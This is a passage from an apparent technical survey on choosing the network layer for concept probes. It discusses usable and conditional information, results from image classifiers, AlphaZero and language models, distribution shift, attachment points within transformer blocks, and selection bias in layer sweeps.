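Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) concluded instead, in *Conditional probing*, that mutual information is the wrong target. A system that gave each sentence a unique serial number would match BERT on mutual information, even though the numbers would be useless for prediction. Usable information distinguishes BERT from such a system. It seems better for comparing layers, since mutual information can never explain an improvement with depth. But using it makes a layer curve (a plot of a probe's score against depth) depend on the type of probe as well as on the network.

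Measurements on real networks are consistent with this distinction, although mutual information is very hard to estimate when a layer has many units. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) compares two kinds of estimate in small networks. On handwritten digits, the estimate that used only the coarse region of activation space each input falls into rose from about 0.95 bits at the first layer to 2.0 at the third. The estimate that also used the exact positions of the activations stayed at 2.7 to 2.8 bits throughout. The first layer already contained the information about the digit, and later layers made more of it visible at a coarse scale.

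### What this predicts for relevant and non-relevant concepts

A general explanation is that early layers contain the concept in a form a simple probe can't read, middle layers make it readable, and late layers may discard it if the task no longer needs it. How closely a particular concept fits this pattern should depend on how it relates to the task.

The class a network is trained to predict should become easier to read at each layer up to the last. The final step of a standard classifier network is a linear classifier, so training directly pushes the last hidden layer towards a form that a linear probe can read. According to Alain and Bengio, earlier layers become linearly readable only as a by-product.

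A relevant concept should become readable at some depth, because the network can use it to reach the answer, but it need not stay readable. "Exactly one is on" is relevant to the two-bit network because it rules out both being on, yet it fades at the output, where only the answer remains.

Training does not optimise a network to make non-relevant concepts readable. If such a concept is simple to compute from the pixels, as overall colour is, a probe should do best in the early layers. If it takes several steps to compute, there may be no good layer, as with "has an open-roof car" in the train networks. But if a non-relevant concept closely tracks a relevant one in the training images, its probe accuracy should vary across layers in much the same way as the relevant one's.

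*Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training* (Kleinman, Achille and colleagues, 2020) tested this with a task from neuroscience. The input gives the proportions of red and green squares in a checkerboard and the colours of a left and a right target. The correct output is the side whose target matches the checkerboard's dominant colour. Neither the dominant colour nor the arrangement of the targets determines the side on its own, so the problem has the same structure as "exactly one is on". The researchers trained small networks on the task and measured usable information at each layer with a small nonlinear probe. In a five-layer network, information about the side was high at every layer, while information about the dominant colour fell to about zero by the last layer. In a larger network with ten possible colours, information about the side rose with depth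 as information about the colour disappeared.

Kleinman and colleagues call the colour irrelevant because it is no longer needed once a layer represents the correct side. The colour is relevant under the definition used for the train concepts, since the task can't be solved without it. Relevance in this second sense therefore predicts that a concept will be readable somewhere in the network, but is a much weaker predictor of whether it will be readable in the last layer.

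Training history also affects what information a layer holds. Kleinman and colleagues trained networks to output the colour, then retrained them to output the side, and some of the colour information remained. They also trained an image classifier to sort ten object classes into two arbitrary groups. Usable information about the ten classes in its last layer rose early in training, then dropped around the hundredth pass through the data. Two networks with the same design and task could therefore have different layer curves because one trained for longer.

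In the bird classifier, "yellow belly" should become readable only after the network has combined colour with body part. Near the output, the activations may mostly reflect the species, so a probe there could do well at detecting birds of yellow-bellied species and worse at detecting whether the belly is visible. The best layer can therefore depend on whether the concept is defined as a trait of the species or as something visible in the image.

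### Has the information gone, or is it only harder to read?

When a linear probe becomes less accurate in late layers, the network may have discarded the concept or encoded it nonlinearly. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) trained linear probes on a chess-playing network and found that some concepts, such as the balance of threats between the two players, were most readable at an early layer and much less readable later. They suggest that later layers use these concepts as intermediate results, but they could not tell from their probes whether the information was gone or had become nonlinear.

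When a probe reads a concept poorly at one layer of a language model, the information is probably still there. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that transformer language models map different texts to different activations, at the start of training and afterwards. They ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two inputs with the same activations, and they built an algorithm that reconstructs the exact text from the activations. If the full activations of every layer determine the text, their mutual information with any property of the text is the same at every depth. Differences in probe performance between layers must then come from how readable the property is, or from the probe using only some of the activations.

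Image classifiers lose information. In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) used a linear decoder to try to reconstruct small patches of each layer's input from its output in nine convolutional networks. Excluding layers whose filters cover a single cell, they recovered nearly all of the variation at the first layer, but only 10 to 40% at the last layer in seven of the nine networks. Some of the rest may still be present in a form that a linear decoder misses. The measure also covers all variation in the input, so it doesn't show whether the lost information was relevant to a particular concept.

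Training a nonlinear probe at the same layers helps separate the two cases. If it restores the accuracy that the linear probe lost, the concept is still there. Otherwise, the information may be gone, as at the output of the two-bit network, or it may be in a form too complicated for that probe to learn from the available labels.

### Conditional probing

An ordinary layer curve doesn't show how much each layer contributed, because a layer may score well only by passing on what it received. It can also score badly while adding something important. Conditional probing, which Hewitt and colleagues introduced in 2021, measures the contribution directly. One trains a probe on a baseline B, such as an earlier layer, and a second probe on B together with the activations Z of the layer under study. The second probe's score minus the first's is the result. With cross-entropy as the score, it estimates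 the conditional usable information

I_V(Z → C | B) = H_V(C|B) − H_V(C|B, Z).

Hewitt's *Conditional Probing and Usable Information* gives an example with parts of speech. "Record" can be a noun or a verb, but a probe that sees each word without its context always assigns it its most common label. This baseline probe gets 75% of the words in a short sentence right. A hypothetical layer represents the part of speech only of words used in an unusual way. A probe on that layer alone gets 25%, so subtracting the baseline gives −50 points and the layer looks useless. A probe that sees both the layer and the context-free words gets 100%, a conditional gain of 25 points.

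The output of the two-bit network behaves similarly. A linear probe scores 75% on either the input or the output alone, but 100% on both together, because x₁ + x₂ − 2h₂ is 1 when exactly one bit is on and 0 otherwise. The output supplies the nonlinear step that a linear probe can't compute. If the baseline is the hidden layer instead of the input, the output adds nothing, since a probe on the hidden layer already scores 100%. The result of conditional probing therefore depends on the baseline.

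In experiments on language models, conditioning on the input layer changed some of the curves. With ordinary probes, Hewitt and colleagues found 0.20 bits of usable information about parts of speech in the first of two context-sensitive layers of ELMo, a pre-transformer model, and 0.16 in the second. With conditioning, they found 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the difference between the layers had come from information already in the individual words. In RoBERTa, a transformer, context-dependent part-of-speech information also lasted into deeper layers than the ordinary curve suggested. Conditioning did not change the trend for named entities or sentiment.

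Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, conditioned each layer on the one immediately before it to measure what it added. They studied seven BERT models, each for a different language, with two pairs of grammatical tasks. Ordinary accuracy peaked on average between the fourth and seventh of the twelve layers, depending on the task. The largest gains over the previous layer came much earlier, on average around the first or second layer. In the part-of-speech tasks, the first three layers supplied about three quarters of the total gain. The best layer for reading a concept can therefore lie well above the layers that contribute most to making it readable. These patterns varied between models, however. The layer with the highest accuracy for common parts of speech ranged from the second in the Turkish model to the sixth in the German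 one.

Conditional probing needs more labelled data than ordinary probing to be reliable, because the combined probe has more inputs and can overfit. Overfitting can make the measured gain negative, although in theory an extra input can never hurt. Kunz and Kuhlmann count negative gains as zero when they calculate each layer's share.

### Other influences on the layer curve

Besides readability and loss of information, part of a curve's shape comes from how the experimenter takes the activations from each layer. Early convolutional layers can have hundreds of thousands of activations, so experimenters often pool them or keep a sample. Pooling hurts most where a concept depends on the arrangement of simple features. Sampling can also favour some layers. Alain and Bengio kept 1,000 random activations at each attachment point of an image classifier, a quarter of the total at one point and less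 than a four-hundredth at another. They found no simple way to make the comparison fair.

Skip connections, which carry activations past one or more layers, can also change the curve. In a residual network, they tend to keep a concept readable once it has become readable. A longer connection can leave the layers it bypasses without useful signal. Alain and Bengio found this after training a 128-layer network with a connection that bypassed the first half. The later layers still worked, which is consistent with the data processing inequality because they received the input through the connection. Likewise, when a probe reads only one token of a transformer, a deeper layer may contain more information at that position than an earlier one did, because attention can bring in information from other tokens.

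Some concepts read better at later layers because the network's filters are small. McGrath and colleagues point out that a network with 3×3 filters needs several layers to trace a bishop's move across a chessboard. Early layers can therefore represent only captures by nearby pieces, and a probe for "can capture the queen" improves gradually as deeper layers take in longer moves.

Layer width, the number of units or channels, can matter more than depth. Spiridonov and colleagues counted the directions that accounted for most of the variation in a layer's input, then compared that count with the layer's number of output channels. Layers with enough channels for all of those directions lost almost nothing, however deep they were. In networks that alternate between wide and narrow layers, such as ResNet50, depth alone was a poor predictor of how much a layer lost. A dip in a layer curve may therefore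 be due to a narrow layer and have little to do with the concept.

A layer's width also affects how many labelled examples a probe needs. Turgeman and Tirer analyse a classifier that assigns each input to the nearer of two class averages, assuming independent noise in every dimension. For two classes that an ideal classifier would separate with 2.3% error, and 100 labelled examples of each, their formula gives an error of about 43% in 100,352 dimensions, the size of ResNet50's last convolutional output, and about 15% in 2,048, the size of its pooled vector, if the classes remain equally distinct. Noise in real activations is not independent, and pooling can blur the difference between classes, so the actual gap may be much smaller. Still, the calculation shows that a probe can do better on a narrower layer simply because it has fewer values to estimate.

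Xu and colleagues define usable information in terms of the best probe in the family, which a few hundred labels may not be enough to find. They show that the error of an estimate typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples and is larger for more complex families. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) instead includes the amount of data in the definition, and processing can increase this kind of information too. The best layer for a probe with 200 labelled images may therefore not be the best for one with 20,000. De Sousa Ribeiro, Leote and Leite (2025), in *Concept Probing*, accordingly choose layers by both how informative the activations are about the concept and how regular they are with respect to it.

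## Which layers have carried which concepts in the networks tested so far?

A layer sweep trains the same kind of probe at every candidate layer of a network and compares the scores. Results that look contradictory often come from probes trained to predict different things. Some probes predict the classes that the network itself outputs, such as bird species, while others predict a concept, such as "yellow belly". Many of the largest recent sweeps train the probe on a new task, like telling dog breeds apart with a network that learned to classify everyday objects. That kind of task draws on many concepts, so the best layer for the task may not be the best layer for any one of them.

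### The network's own classes

The oldest result, from Alain and Bengio, is also the most regular. They attached linear probes to a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and had every probe predict those classes. A probe on the input was wrong 99% of the time. The error fell to 88% by the end of the first of the network's four stages, 76% by the end of the second, 51% by the end of the third and 31% at the last block. Across the 16 blocks, the error rose only once, by one percentage point, at the start of the third stage. In Inception v3, another ImageNet classifier, the error at 17 attachment points also fell almost without interruption.

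Alain and Bengio averaged each channel of the ResNet50 over the image, so a probe in the first stage received 256 numbers and a probe in the last received 2,048. The error may therefore have fallen between stages partly because later probes had more inputs. But it also fell within stages, where the number of inputs stays the same, going from 77% to 51% over the six blocks of the third stage.

Probe accuracy can rise with depth even before training. Alain and Bengio found that in a small network for handwritten digits, probe error fell from 8% to 2% with depth while the weights were still random. Digits are much easier to tell apart than photographs, so random layers probably improve probe accuracy less in a network like ResNet50.

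The classes a network was trained to output become easier for a probe to read in layers closer to the output, as expected from how training shapes the last hidden layer. Other concepts may not follow this pattern.

### Colours, textures and objects in image classifiers

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) looked for concepts in single units instead of training probes on whole layers. They assembled Broden, a collection of images labelled for about 1,200 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes, with most concepts marked pixel by pixel. For each convolutional unit, they marked the places where its activation was in its top 0.5% and compared them with the places where each concept appeared. They counted the unit as a detector for a concept if the overlap was more than 4% of the total area the two covered.

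In AlexNet, an early image classifier with five convolutional layers, colours and textures dominated the first two layers, while more detectors for objects and parts appeared in the fifth. A follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports that scene detectors are also more common in the fourth and fifth layers. The evidence is firmer for the deep layers, where human raters accepted 71% of the method's labels for units they could interpret, compared with 37% in the first layer.

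This ordering doesn't establish where a probe would work best, because a layer with no unit for "yellow" may still let a probe read yellow from many units together. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's fifth layer, which replaces each unit with a weighted combination of all of them. The number of concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. But the rotated layer contains the same information, and a linear probe could do just as well on it because the probe's weights can undo the rotation.

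Chyung, Tsang and Liu (2019), in *Extracting Interpretable Concept-Based Decision Trees from CNNs*, trained probes for Broden concepts on each of the four stages of an ImageNet ResNet50, after averaging the channels over the image and compressing the activations. They kept the roughly 200 concepts with at least 1,000 labelled images and trained each probe on equal numbers of positives and negatives. The third stage had the highest average accuracy, 84.4%, and the most concepts above 75%. Alain and Bengio had also tested a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, and found the fourth stage far better than the third for the ImageNet classes. The last stage evidently makes the network's own classes easier to separate but concepts in general somewhat harder to read.

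An average over 200 concepts can hide large differences between them. Colours were generally the easiest concepts at every stage, and the five concepts that probes read best from the third stage were all colours. This is compatible with Network Dissection, since colour can have its own units in early layers and still be readable from combinations of units in later ones. Colours may have been easier because they have more labels. Broden has about 59,000 labelled images per colour, compared with about 850 per part, and Chyung and colleagues found that concepts with more labelled examples generally reached higher accuracy.

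In *Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs*, Chorna, Tarelkina and colleagues (2025) trained logistic probes on the layers of several convolutional networks, which they had fine-tuned on small tasks such as telling huskies from wolves. They found colours and textures mainly in earlier layers and object parts in deeper ones, which seems to confirm the order found in earlier work. However, they compared layers by the average probability that the probes gave to a concept, not by how often the probes were right. A probe that wrongly reported stripes in every picture would therefore score highly. In three of the five datasets, the concept labels also came from CLIP instead of people.

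The evidence that early layers represent colours and late layers represent objects comes mostly from studies of single units. For probes in image classifiers, the best direct evidence is Chyung and colleagues' comparison of only four depths. It favours a layer before the last stage but doesn't identify the best depth for each type of concept.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero allows a finer comparison, with far more reliable labels. Its network takes a chess position, passes it through 20 residual blocks, and outputs a preference for each move and the expected result of the game. McGrath and colleagues trained linear probes after every block, using up to 100,000 positions from human games. Programs computed the labels exactly. Some concepts were parts of the scoring function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and the researchers defined another 116 themselves. Every block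 outputs 16,384 activations, so differences between probes at different depths can't come from the number of inputs.

For concepts with a numerical value, the score was r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always predicts the average. For yes-or-no concepts, it was accuracy above guessing. The curves took several shapes.

| Concept | How well probes read it at different depths |
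|---|---|
| Number of pieces one player has | Well at every layer, including the input |
| A player can capture the queen | Better over the early layers |
| Stockfish's overall score for the position | r² above 0.75 after 10 blocks |
| The opponent threatens checkmate on the next move | Better throughout the network |
| Stockfish's scores for threats and material | Best at an early layer, then much worse |
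| Number of pawns on the same colour of square as a bishop | Poorly at every layer |

The definition of a concept can affect how probe performance changes with depth. Probes did worse in later layers at predicting Stockfish's material score, which depends partly on where the pieces stand, but better at predicting the plain difference between the two players' piece counts.

McGrath and colleagues repeated the sweep on a second, separately trained AlphaZero network and obtained very similar curves, so the shapes are not accidents of one training run. But the penalty they used to avoid overfitting, which pushes most of a probe's weights to zero, may have influenced the shapes. A probe trained this way does worse when a concept is spread over many units, even if a linear combination of all of them would reveal it. Some of the late declines could reflect concepts becoming more spread out in later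 layers.

The decline also depended on the concept. On the same positions and late layers, probes became worse at detecting threats in general but better at detecting threats of checkmate. If late layers were simply worse at representing these positions, both results would probably have declined.

### Distribution shift and the decline in late layers

Several newer studies attribute much of the decline in late layers to distribution shift, which occurs when a network or probe is used on data unlike its training data. The images used to train the probe may differ from those used to train the network, or the probe may later be used on images unlike those it was trained on.

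In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization* ("OOD" means "out of distribution"), Uselis and Oh (2025) froze published networks and trained linear classifiers on the last hidden layer and on earlier ones. The classifiers predicted the labels the network had learned, but on altered images. In one dataset, the digits were recoloured so that colour no longer revealed the digit. For others, the researchers used photographs with added noise, or measured accuracy on the group of faces that a classifier handled worst.

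The classifiers were first trained on many altered images. The table shows how many percentage points better the best earlier layer was than the last hidden layer.

| Altered images | ResNets | Vision transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Digits in misleading colours | +16.8 | +1.1 |
| Corrupted photographs, 10 classes | +6.3 | +1.3 |
| Corrupted photographs, 100 classes | +1.6 | −0.2 |
| Faces, worst group | +6.3 | not tested |

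When training used about 3% as many altered images, the advantage on the faces grew to 27 points. Uselis and Oh then trained classifiers on only the original images and used altered images only to select the layer. On another set of faces, an earlier layer scored about 20 points higher than the last layer.

The steady rise that Alain and Bengio found therefore depends on familiar images. When the images change, even the network's own classes can be easier to read from a layer before the last. Uselis and Oh suggest that neural collapse may be the reason. Late in training, the last layer's activations for all images of a class gather around a single point, which suits the training classes but removes differences that might matter for other data. Nonlinear classifiers gave similar results, so nonlinear encoding in the last layer does not seem to be the whole problem. The small effects in vision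 transformers suggest that a network's design matters too.

Skean and colleagues had reported that middle layers beat the final layer in language models, but among image models only in one that learns by predicting an image piece by piece. They concluded that this style of training was the cause. In *Layer by layer, module by module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) noticed that the image tests had all used ImageNet, which was part of the models' training data. They tested an 86-million-parameter vision transformer on 11 other image datasets, with probes that predicted each dataset's own classes.

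For each set, they probed the layers of the pretrained network, then fine-tuned a copy on the set and probed its layers too. They had no direct measure of distribution shift, so they assumed it was larger where fine-tuning improved accuracy more. On photographs of flowers, where the improvement was small, the pretrained network's late layers did well. On images with heavy speckle noise, where the improvement was large, the late layers did much worse than the middle ones. After fine-tuning, the last layer was best on every set.

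Fine-tuning in this experiment both shows the network the new images and trains it to output the new classes. That training should make the new classes readable near the end of the network, just as training on ImageNet does for ImageNet classes. The result shows that a mismatch between pretraining and probing makes late layers worse, but it doesn't separate the effect of unfamiliar images from that of unfamiliar labels. This matters for concept probes because someone who probes a bird classifier for "yellow belly" may use the same kind of photographs it was trained on, so that only the label is new.

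*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study that separates the two better. It trained probes on clean photographs of ten kinds of object and tested them on corrupted photographs with the same labels. Across 15 image models and five kinds of corruption, such as blur and snow, the best depth moved towards the input as the corruption became more severe, and its advantage over the last layer grew.

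Unfamiliar images alone can therefore cause a decline in late layers. A yellow-belly probe trained on sharp photographs but used on blurred ones may need an earlier layer than tests on sharp photographs suggest. The AlphaZero results still need a second explanation, because a general shift would not make one kind of threat harder to read and another easier. McGrath and colleagues suggest that later layers use some concepts only as intermediate results, which would fit this pattern.

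### Attachment points within a transformer block

Odonnat and his collaborators also compared eight attachment points inside every block. These include the residual stream, the outputs of the attention and feedforward parts, and the normalisation steps before each of those two parts, which rescale each token's activations to a standard size. The feedforward part expands each token's activations, typically to four times as many numbers, applies a nonlinear function to them, and compresses them again. The output of the nonlinear function is the feedforward activation. Most people probe the residual stream at the end of the block instead.

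In the study of the single vision transformer, the best attachment point depended on the images. The table gives the accuracy at the best layer for four of the eight points.

| Images | Residual stream | Second normalisation | Feedforward activation | Feedforward output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 96.6% | 96.6% | 91.6% | 95.2% |
| Everyday objects | 92.1% | 92.2% | 85.3% | 90.0% |
| Same, with motion blur | 67.8% | 67.8% | 71.2% | 60.9% |
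| Same, with speckle noise | 59.8% | 60.0% | 63.4% | 58.0% |
| Sketches | 33.0% | 33.1% | 34.9% | 28.5% |

The feedforward activation was the best place to probe on seven of the 11 sets, where it beat the residual stream by 1.0 to 3.7 percentage points. On three easy sets it was 5 to 7 points worse. Odonnat and colleagues suggest that expanding the activations helps separate features and that the nonlinear function then filters out noise.

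The expansion alone can't help a linear probe. Because the expansion is linear, a probe on the normalised stream can match any linear probe on the expanded values by adjusting its weights. The measured scores before and after the expansion were indeed mostly close. The gain must come from the nonlinear function, which produces features that a linear probe could not compute from the normalised stream.

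The low scores for easy images are doubtful for a similar reason. The feedforward output is a linear function of the feedforward activation, so the best linear probe on the activation should do at least as well as the best one on the output. On clean photographs of everyday objects, the trained activation probe did 4.7 points worse. The activation contained the information, but training probably failed to find the best probe among four times as many weights.

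The larger study supports this reading. Odonnat and colleagues trained nearly 90,000 probes on 15 image models, with 22 million to 7 billion parameters, and 18 image datasets. This time they rescaled every activation to a common range of variation first, which usually makes probes easier to train. They also averaged over all patches, whereas the smaller study used a single summary token. The feedforward activation was the best place to probe in 64.8% of the 270 combinations of model and dataset, compared with 9.3% for the second normalisation and 5.9% for the residual stream. Its disadvantage on easy images largely disappeared.

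The best layer for probing the feedforward activation was usually in the second half of the network, and most often the last layer. Middle layers were better for drawings from the game *Quick, Draw!*, which look very unlike photographs. In the smaller study, the activation had done badly in the last layers when the shift was strong. The feedforward activation was often worth probing in both studies, but the results differ on how far up the network it stays useful. The different choice of tokens may be one reason.

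Averaging over patches may also have lowered the residual stream's scores. Some vision transformers learn to classify from the summary token, so their training does not directly shape the average of the patches. On flowers, a 307-million-parameter model of this family scored 89.9% from the averaged patches at the last layer, while the smaller study's 86-million-parameter model reached 96.6% from the summary token at its best layer. Other differences between the experiments could contribute to the gap.

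These best points were all chosen using test results, so the gains are upper limits on what someone could achieve by choosing in advance. Using the best point removed 15.7% of the errors for the model family with the least pretraining data and 7.6% for DINOv3, the family with the most. This fits the distribution-shift explanation, since pretraining on more kinds of image leaves fewer kinds outside the training data. But the families also differ in their training methods, so the comparison doesn't prove that explanation.

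### Whole tasks in language models

The same study covers nine language models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Llama3 and Gemma3 families. The researchers trained probes on 24 text classification tasks in 31 languages and compared their average accuracy over all tasks. Accuracy was highest around 70% of the way through the Qwen3 models and near 50% in the other two families. The second normalisation was the best attachment point in all but one model, and the residual stream at the end of the block was never the best.

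From these results, Odonnat and colleagues proposed attaching probes at a fixed point, the second normalisation at 60% depth. The table compares this point with the residual stream in four of the models.

| Model | Residual stream, last layer | Residual stream, 60% depth | Second normalisation, 60% depth | Best of all points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 57.6% | 58.3% | 61.1% | 61.6% |
| Llama3 1B | 56.6% | 55.5% | 58.6% | 58.6% |
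| Llama3 8B | 59.9% | 61.3% | 62.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma3 12B | 61.5% | 62.6% | 64.2% | 64.3% |

Over all nine models, moving the probe from the last layer to 60% depth in the residual stream gained only about half a percentage point. Moving it to the second normalisation at the same depth gained 2.4 points in total, so most of the improvement came from the position within the block. This is plausibly because the probes read an average over all tokens. A few tokens with very large activations can dominate that average in the raw residual stream, whereas normalisation first puts the tokens on a similar scale. If so, the advantage could be smaller for a probe that reads a single token.

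The fixed choice of 60% depth beat the last layer's residual stream in 77.8% of the model-task combinations. It was chosen because it was the average best depth in these same nine models, so it may do somewhat worse in others. The figures also average over tasks as varied as classifying news and detecting sentiment, so they are little help in finding the best depth for a particular concept.

### Properties of words

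*Where meaning lives* (Tikhomirova and Wulff, 2026) trained separate probes for 58 measures of English words, including how common a word is, how concrete its meaning is and how pleasant people find it. Most of the measures came from human ratings or reaction times. The paper probed five encoders, which process a whole text at once, and five decoders, which process it from left to right to predict the next token. The encoders had 24 layers each, and the decoders had between 24 and 64.

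The properties appeared in a similar order in all ten models. Probes read how common a word is best at a relatively early depth, and its emotional and sensory qualities best at later depths. To compare the order across models, Tikhomirova and Wulff calculated an average depth for each property, weighted by how well the probe read it at each layer. The orders in any two models correlated above 0.30, and those in some models of the same type correlated above 0.70. Many of the properties are related (common words, for example, also tend to be familiar and learned early), so the 58 curves are not independent evidence.

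The shape of the curves depended on how the researchers obtained a word's activations. The peaks were sharper and came in later layers when they gave the model the word by itself. Averaging the word's activations over 50 natural sentences made every property easier to read and flattened the curves, so that large parts of the network stayed within 80 to 90% of the best score. With enough context, choosing a layer far from the best one therefore lowers the score only a little.

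The final layer was never the best for any property in any model when layers were ranked by selectivity, which is the probe's score on the real ratings minus its score on shuffled ones. In the encoders, only 7.4% of the best layers were in the last fifth of the network by selectivity, compared with 29.7% by the score on the real ratings alone. The scores on shuffled ratings were negative, meaning the probes did worse than if they had always guessed the average. Subtracting a negative number raises selectivity, so a layer can gain selectivity just because its probe does worse on shuffled ratings. The score on the real ratings is more relevant for accurate prediction, and by that measure late encoder layers are often a good choice. In the decoders, the last fifth had fewer than 1% of the best layers by either measure.

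### Are harder concepts readable later?

In *Exploring Concept Depth*, Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024) proposed that language models acquire more complex concepts in deeper layers. They trained linear probes on nine language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using nine datasets about facts, emotions and reasoning. The following table shows the probes' accuracy on four of the datasets in a 32-layer Llama 2 model.

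| What the probe predicted | First layer | 25% depth | 50% | 67% | 83% | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a city is in the stated country | 48.7% | 93.0% | 99.7% | 99.5% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Whether a film review is positive | 73.0% | 91.4% | 94.1% | 93.9% | 93.9% | 94.4% |
| The answer to a yes-or-no question that requires several facts | 58.4% | 65.7% | 74.0% | 72.9% | 69.9% | 67.0% |
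| Whether a coin shows heads after a series of flips | 54.5% | 61.5% | 91.5% | 90.0% | 88.0% | 81.5% |

The reasoning problems became readable later in the network than the cities and film reviews. A quarter of the way through, the probes for cities and film reviews had made more than 85% of their eventual improvement over the first layer, compared with 47% for the questions that require several facts and 19% for the coin problem. Three of the four labels reached their highest score at the same depth, 50%, so difficulty affected when accuracy began to rise more than where it peaked. Accuracy on the harder labels also fell more after the peak. In one Gemma model, accuracy on the coin problem fell from 88% at 67% depth to 57% at the last layer. The coin dataset has only about 100 test questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but this drop is far too large to be chance.

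The general claim that easier concepts can be read at shallower layers is partly circular, because Jin and colleagues classed a dataset as easy if probes could read it at a shallow or middle depth. They also ranked the datasets by how accurately another language model answered them. By that ranking, detecting sarcasm was harder than answering the questions that require several facts, but probes read sarcasm much more easily, with 89% accuracy a quarter of the way through the Llama model.

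Unbalanced data seems to explain one apparent example of early understanding. For statements of common knowledge, accuracy hardly changed with depth, and Jin and colleagues concluded that the models had grasped the task in their shallow layers. In the Llama model, however, the first-layer probe reached 74% accuracy with an F1 score (a measure of success on the positive cases) of only 0.03, because it gave nearly every statement the more common label. The probes' AUROC showed an ordinary gradual improvement, from 0.62 at the first layer to 0.74 in the middle. A layer sweep on unbalanced data should therefore use AUROC or balanced test examples.

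Probes could read the same information at a smaller relative depth in larger models. A quarter of the way through the network, accuracy on the city statements was 58% in a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters and 81% in one with 7 billion. When Jin and colleagues put meaningless letters in front of each text, the probes needed deeper layers. In the image models, corruption instead moved the best depth towards the input. The two results don't directly conflict, because the image probes had learned only from clean examples, and a few stray letters leave the rest of a text intact.

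### The common pattern and its exceptions

On data similar to the training data, the classes a network was trained to output are easiest to read at or near the last layer. For other concepts, the best layer tends to be earlier, most often between the middle and the last few layers. Concepts that are simple to compute become readable in earlier layers than those that combine several pieces of information. On images unlike the training data, the best layer is further from the output.

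The final layer is sometimes a good choice for new labels, though. In the 32-layer Llama model, it gave the highest accuracy of the six depths for hate speech, 83.1%, and for the sentiment of single sentences from film reviews, 93.5%. On four of the 18 image sets, including flowers and pets, no attachment point in a 307-million-parameter DINOv3 model beat the last layer's residual stream. In the smallest Llama3 model, the residual stream was 1.1 points worse at 60% depth than at the end.

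Work on ResNets provides the most relevant exception for the bird classifier. Chyung and colleagues found the third of the four stages best on average, whereas de Sousa Ribeiro, Leote and Leite probed only the fourth because the earlier ones did not yet seem to capture their concepts. The kinds of concepts may explain the difference. Chyung and colleagues read general properties such as "black", "sky" and "building" from a network trained on ImageNet, a task that does little to keep such properties readable up to the final layers. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues mostly wanted concepts relevant to the network's own task, such as "yellow belly". These may take longer to form and remain readable closer to the output, so the last two stages of a bird classifier are both reasonable to probe.

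## How can the layer be chosen?

The published sweeps still leave many candidate layers. The last two stages of the bird classifier's ResNet50 contain nine blocks, and the second half of a 32-layer language model contains 16 layers. The usual way to pick one is to run a sweep of one's own and keep the best layer. The alternatives are to replace the probe with a score that takes less computation, fix the depth in advance, or follow how the concept's direction changes from layer to layer.

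### A full sweep on validation data

A sweep used to choose a layer needs three separate sets of labelled images. The experimenter trains one probe per layer on the training images, scores every probe on the validation images, and selects the layer with the highest score. The experimenter then scores only that layer's probe on the test images, which were not used for training or selection.

Comparing layers is fair only if the probe at each layer is equally well tuned. Layers differ in the number and scale of their activations, so a penalty that prevents overfitting at one layer may be too weak or too strong at another. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues tried nine penalty strengths, from 0.01 to 100, for one of their linear probes. Repeating such a search at each layer takes more computation, but without it a probe can perform worse at one layer only because the penalty strength did not suit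 that layer.

How the images are split between training and validation also affects which layer scores best. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* tests its probes for an animal's sex with one individual, or one entire zoo, left out of training, so a probe can't succeed by recognising an animal it has already seen. Similarly, if photographs of hooded warblers appear in both the training and validation sets, a yellow-belly probe on the bird classifier can score well by recognising the species, which favours layers near the output. Leaving whole species out of training would favour a layer from which the probe can read the belly's visible colour.

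A sweep uses up labels, which are scarce in probing. With 500 labelled images and a quarter set aside for validation, each layer's score comes from only 125 images, too few to rank layers whose scores differ by two or three percentage points.

### Why the winning score is too high

The highest score in a sweep tends to overstate how well the winning probe will do on new images. Suppose that a probe at any of three layers would be right on 80% of all possible images. An experimenter divides 300 labelled images into three folds of 100, then scores probes on each fold after training them on the other two. The scores in the table are invented, but they vary about as much as real ones would, since the standard error for 100 images is four percentage points.

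| | Fold 1 | Fold 2 | Fold 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4 | 84% | 77% | 79% | 80% |
| Layer 8 | 79% | 86% | 81% | 82% |
| Layer 12 | 80% | 77% | 77% | 78% |
| Layer chosen on the other two folds | 79% (layer 8) | 77% (layer 4) | 81% (layer 8) | 79% |

Layer 8 has the highest average, so someone who reports the best layer's score would report 82%. The extra two points are luck, because the same images are used to choose the layer and to score it, and layer 8 happened to do well on them, particularly on those in fold 2.

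In the last row, the experimenter uses different folds to choose the layer and to score it. For fold 2, they choose layer 4 because it has the highest average on folds 1 and 3, then record its score on fold 2. Layer 8's lucky 86% no longer counts, because layer 8 does not have the highest average on the other folds. The result is 79%, which is one point too low in this example but would be right on average over many repetitions.

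The bias grows with the number of layers compared. If all the layers are equally good and their errors are independent, the best score exceeds the true accuracy by about 1.6 standard errors on average with 12 layers and 2.1 with 32. With 100 images and a true accuracy of 80%, that is roughly 6 and 8 percentage points. In practice the errors are correlated, because the probes tend to fail on the same images. With a correlation of 0.75 between the layers' errors, the bias would be half as large.

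### Nested cross-validation

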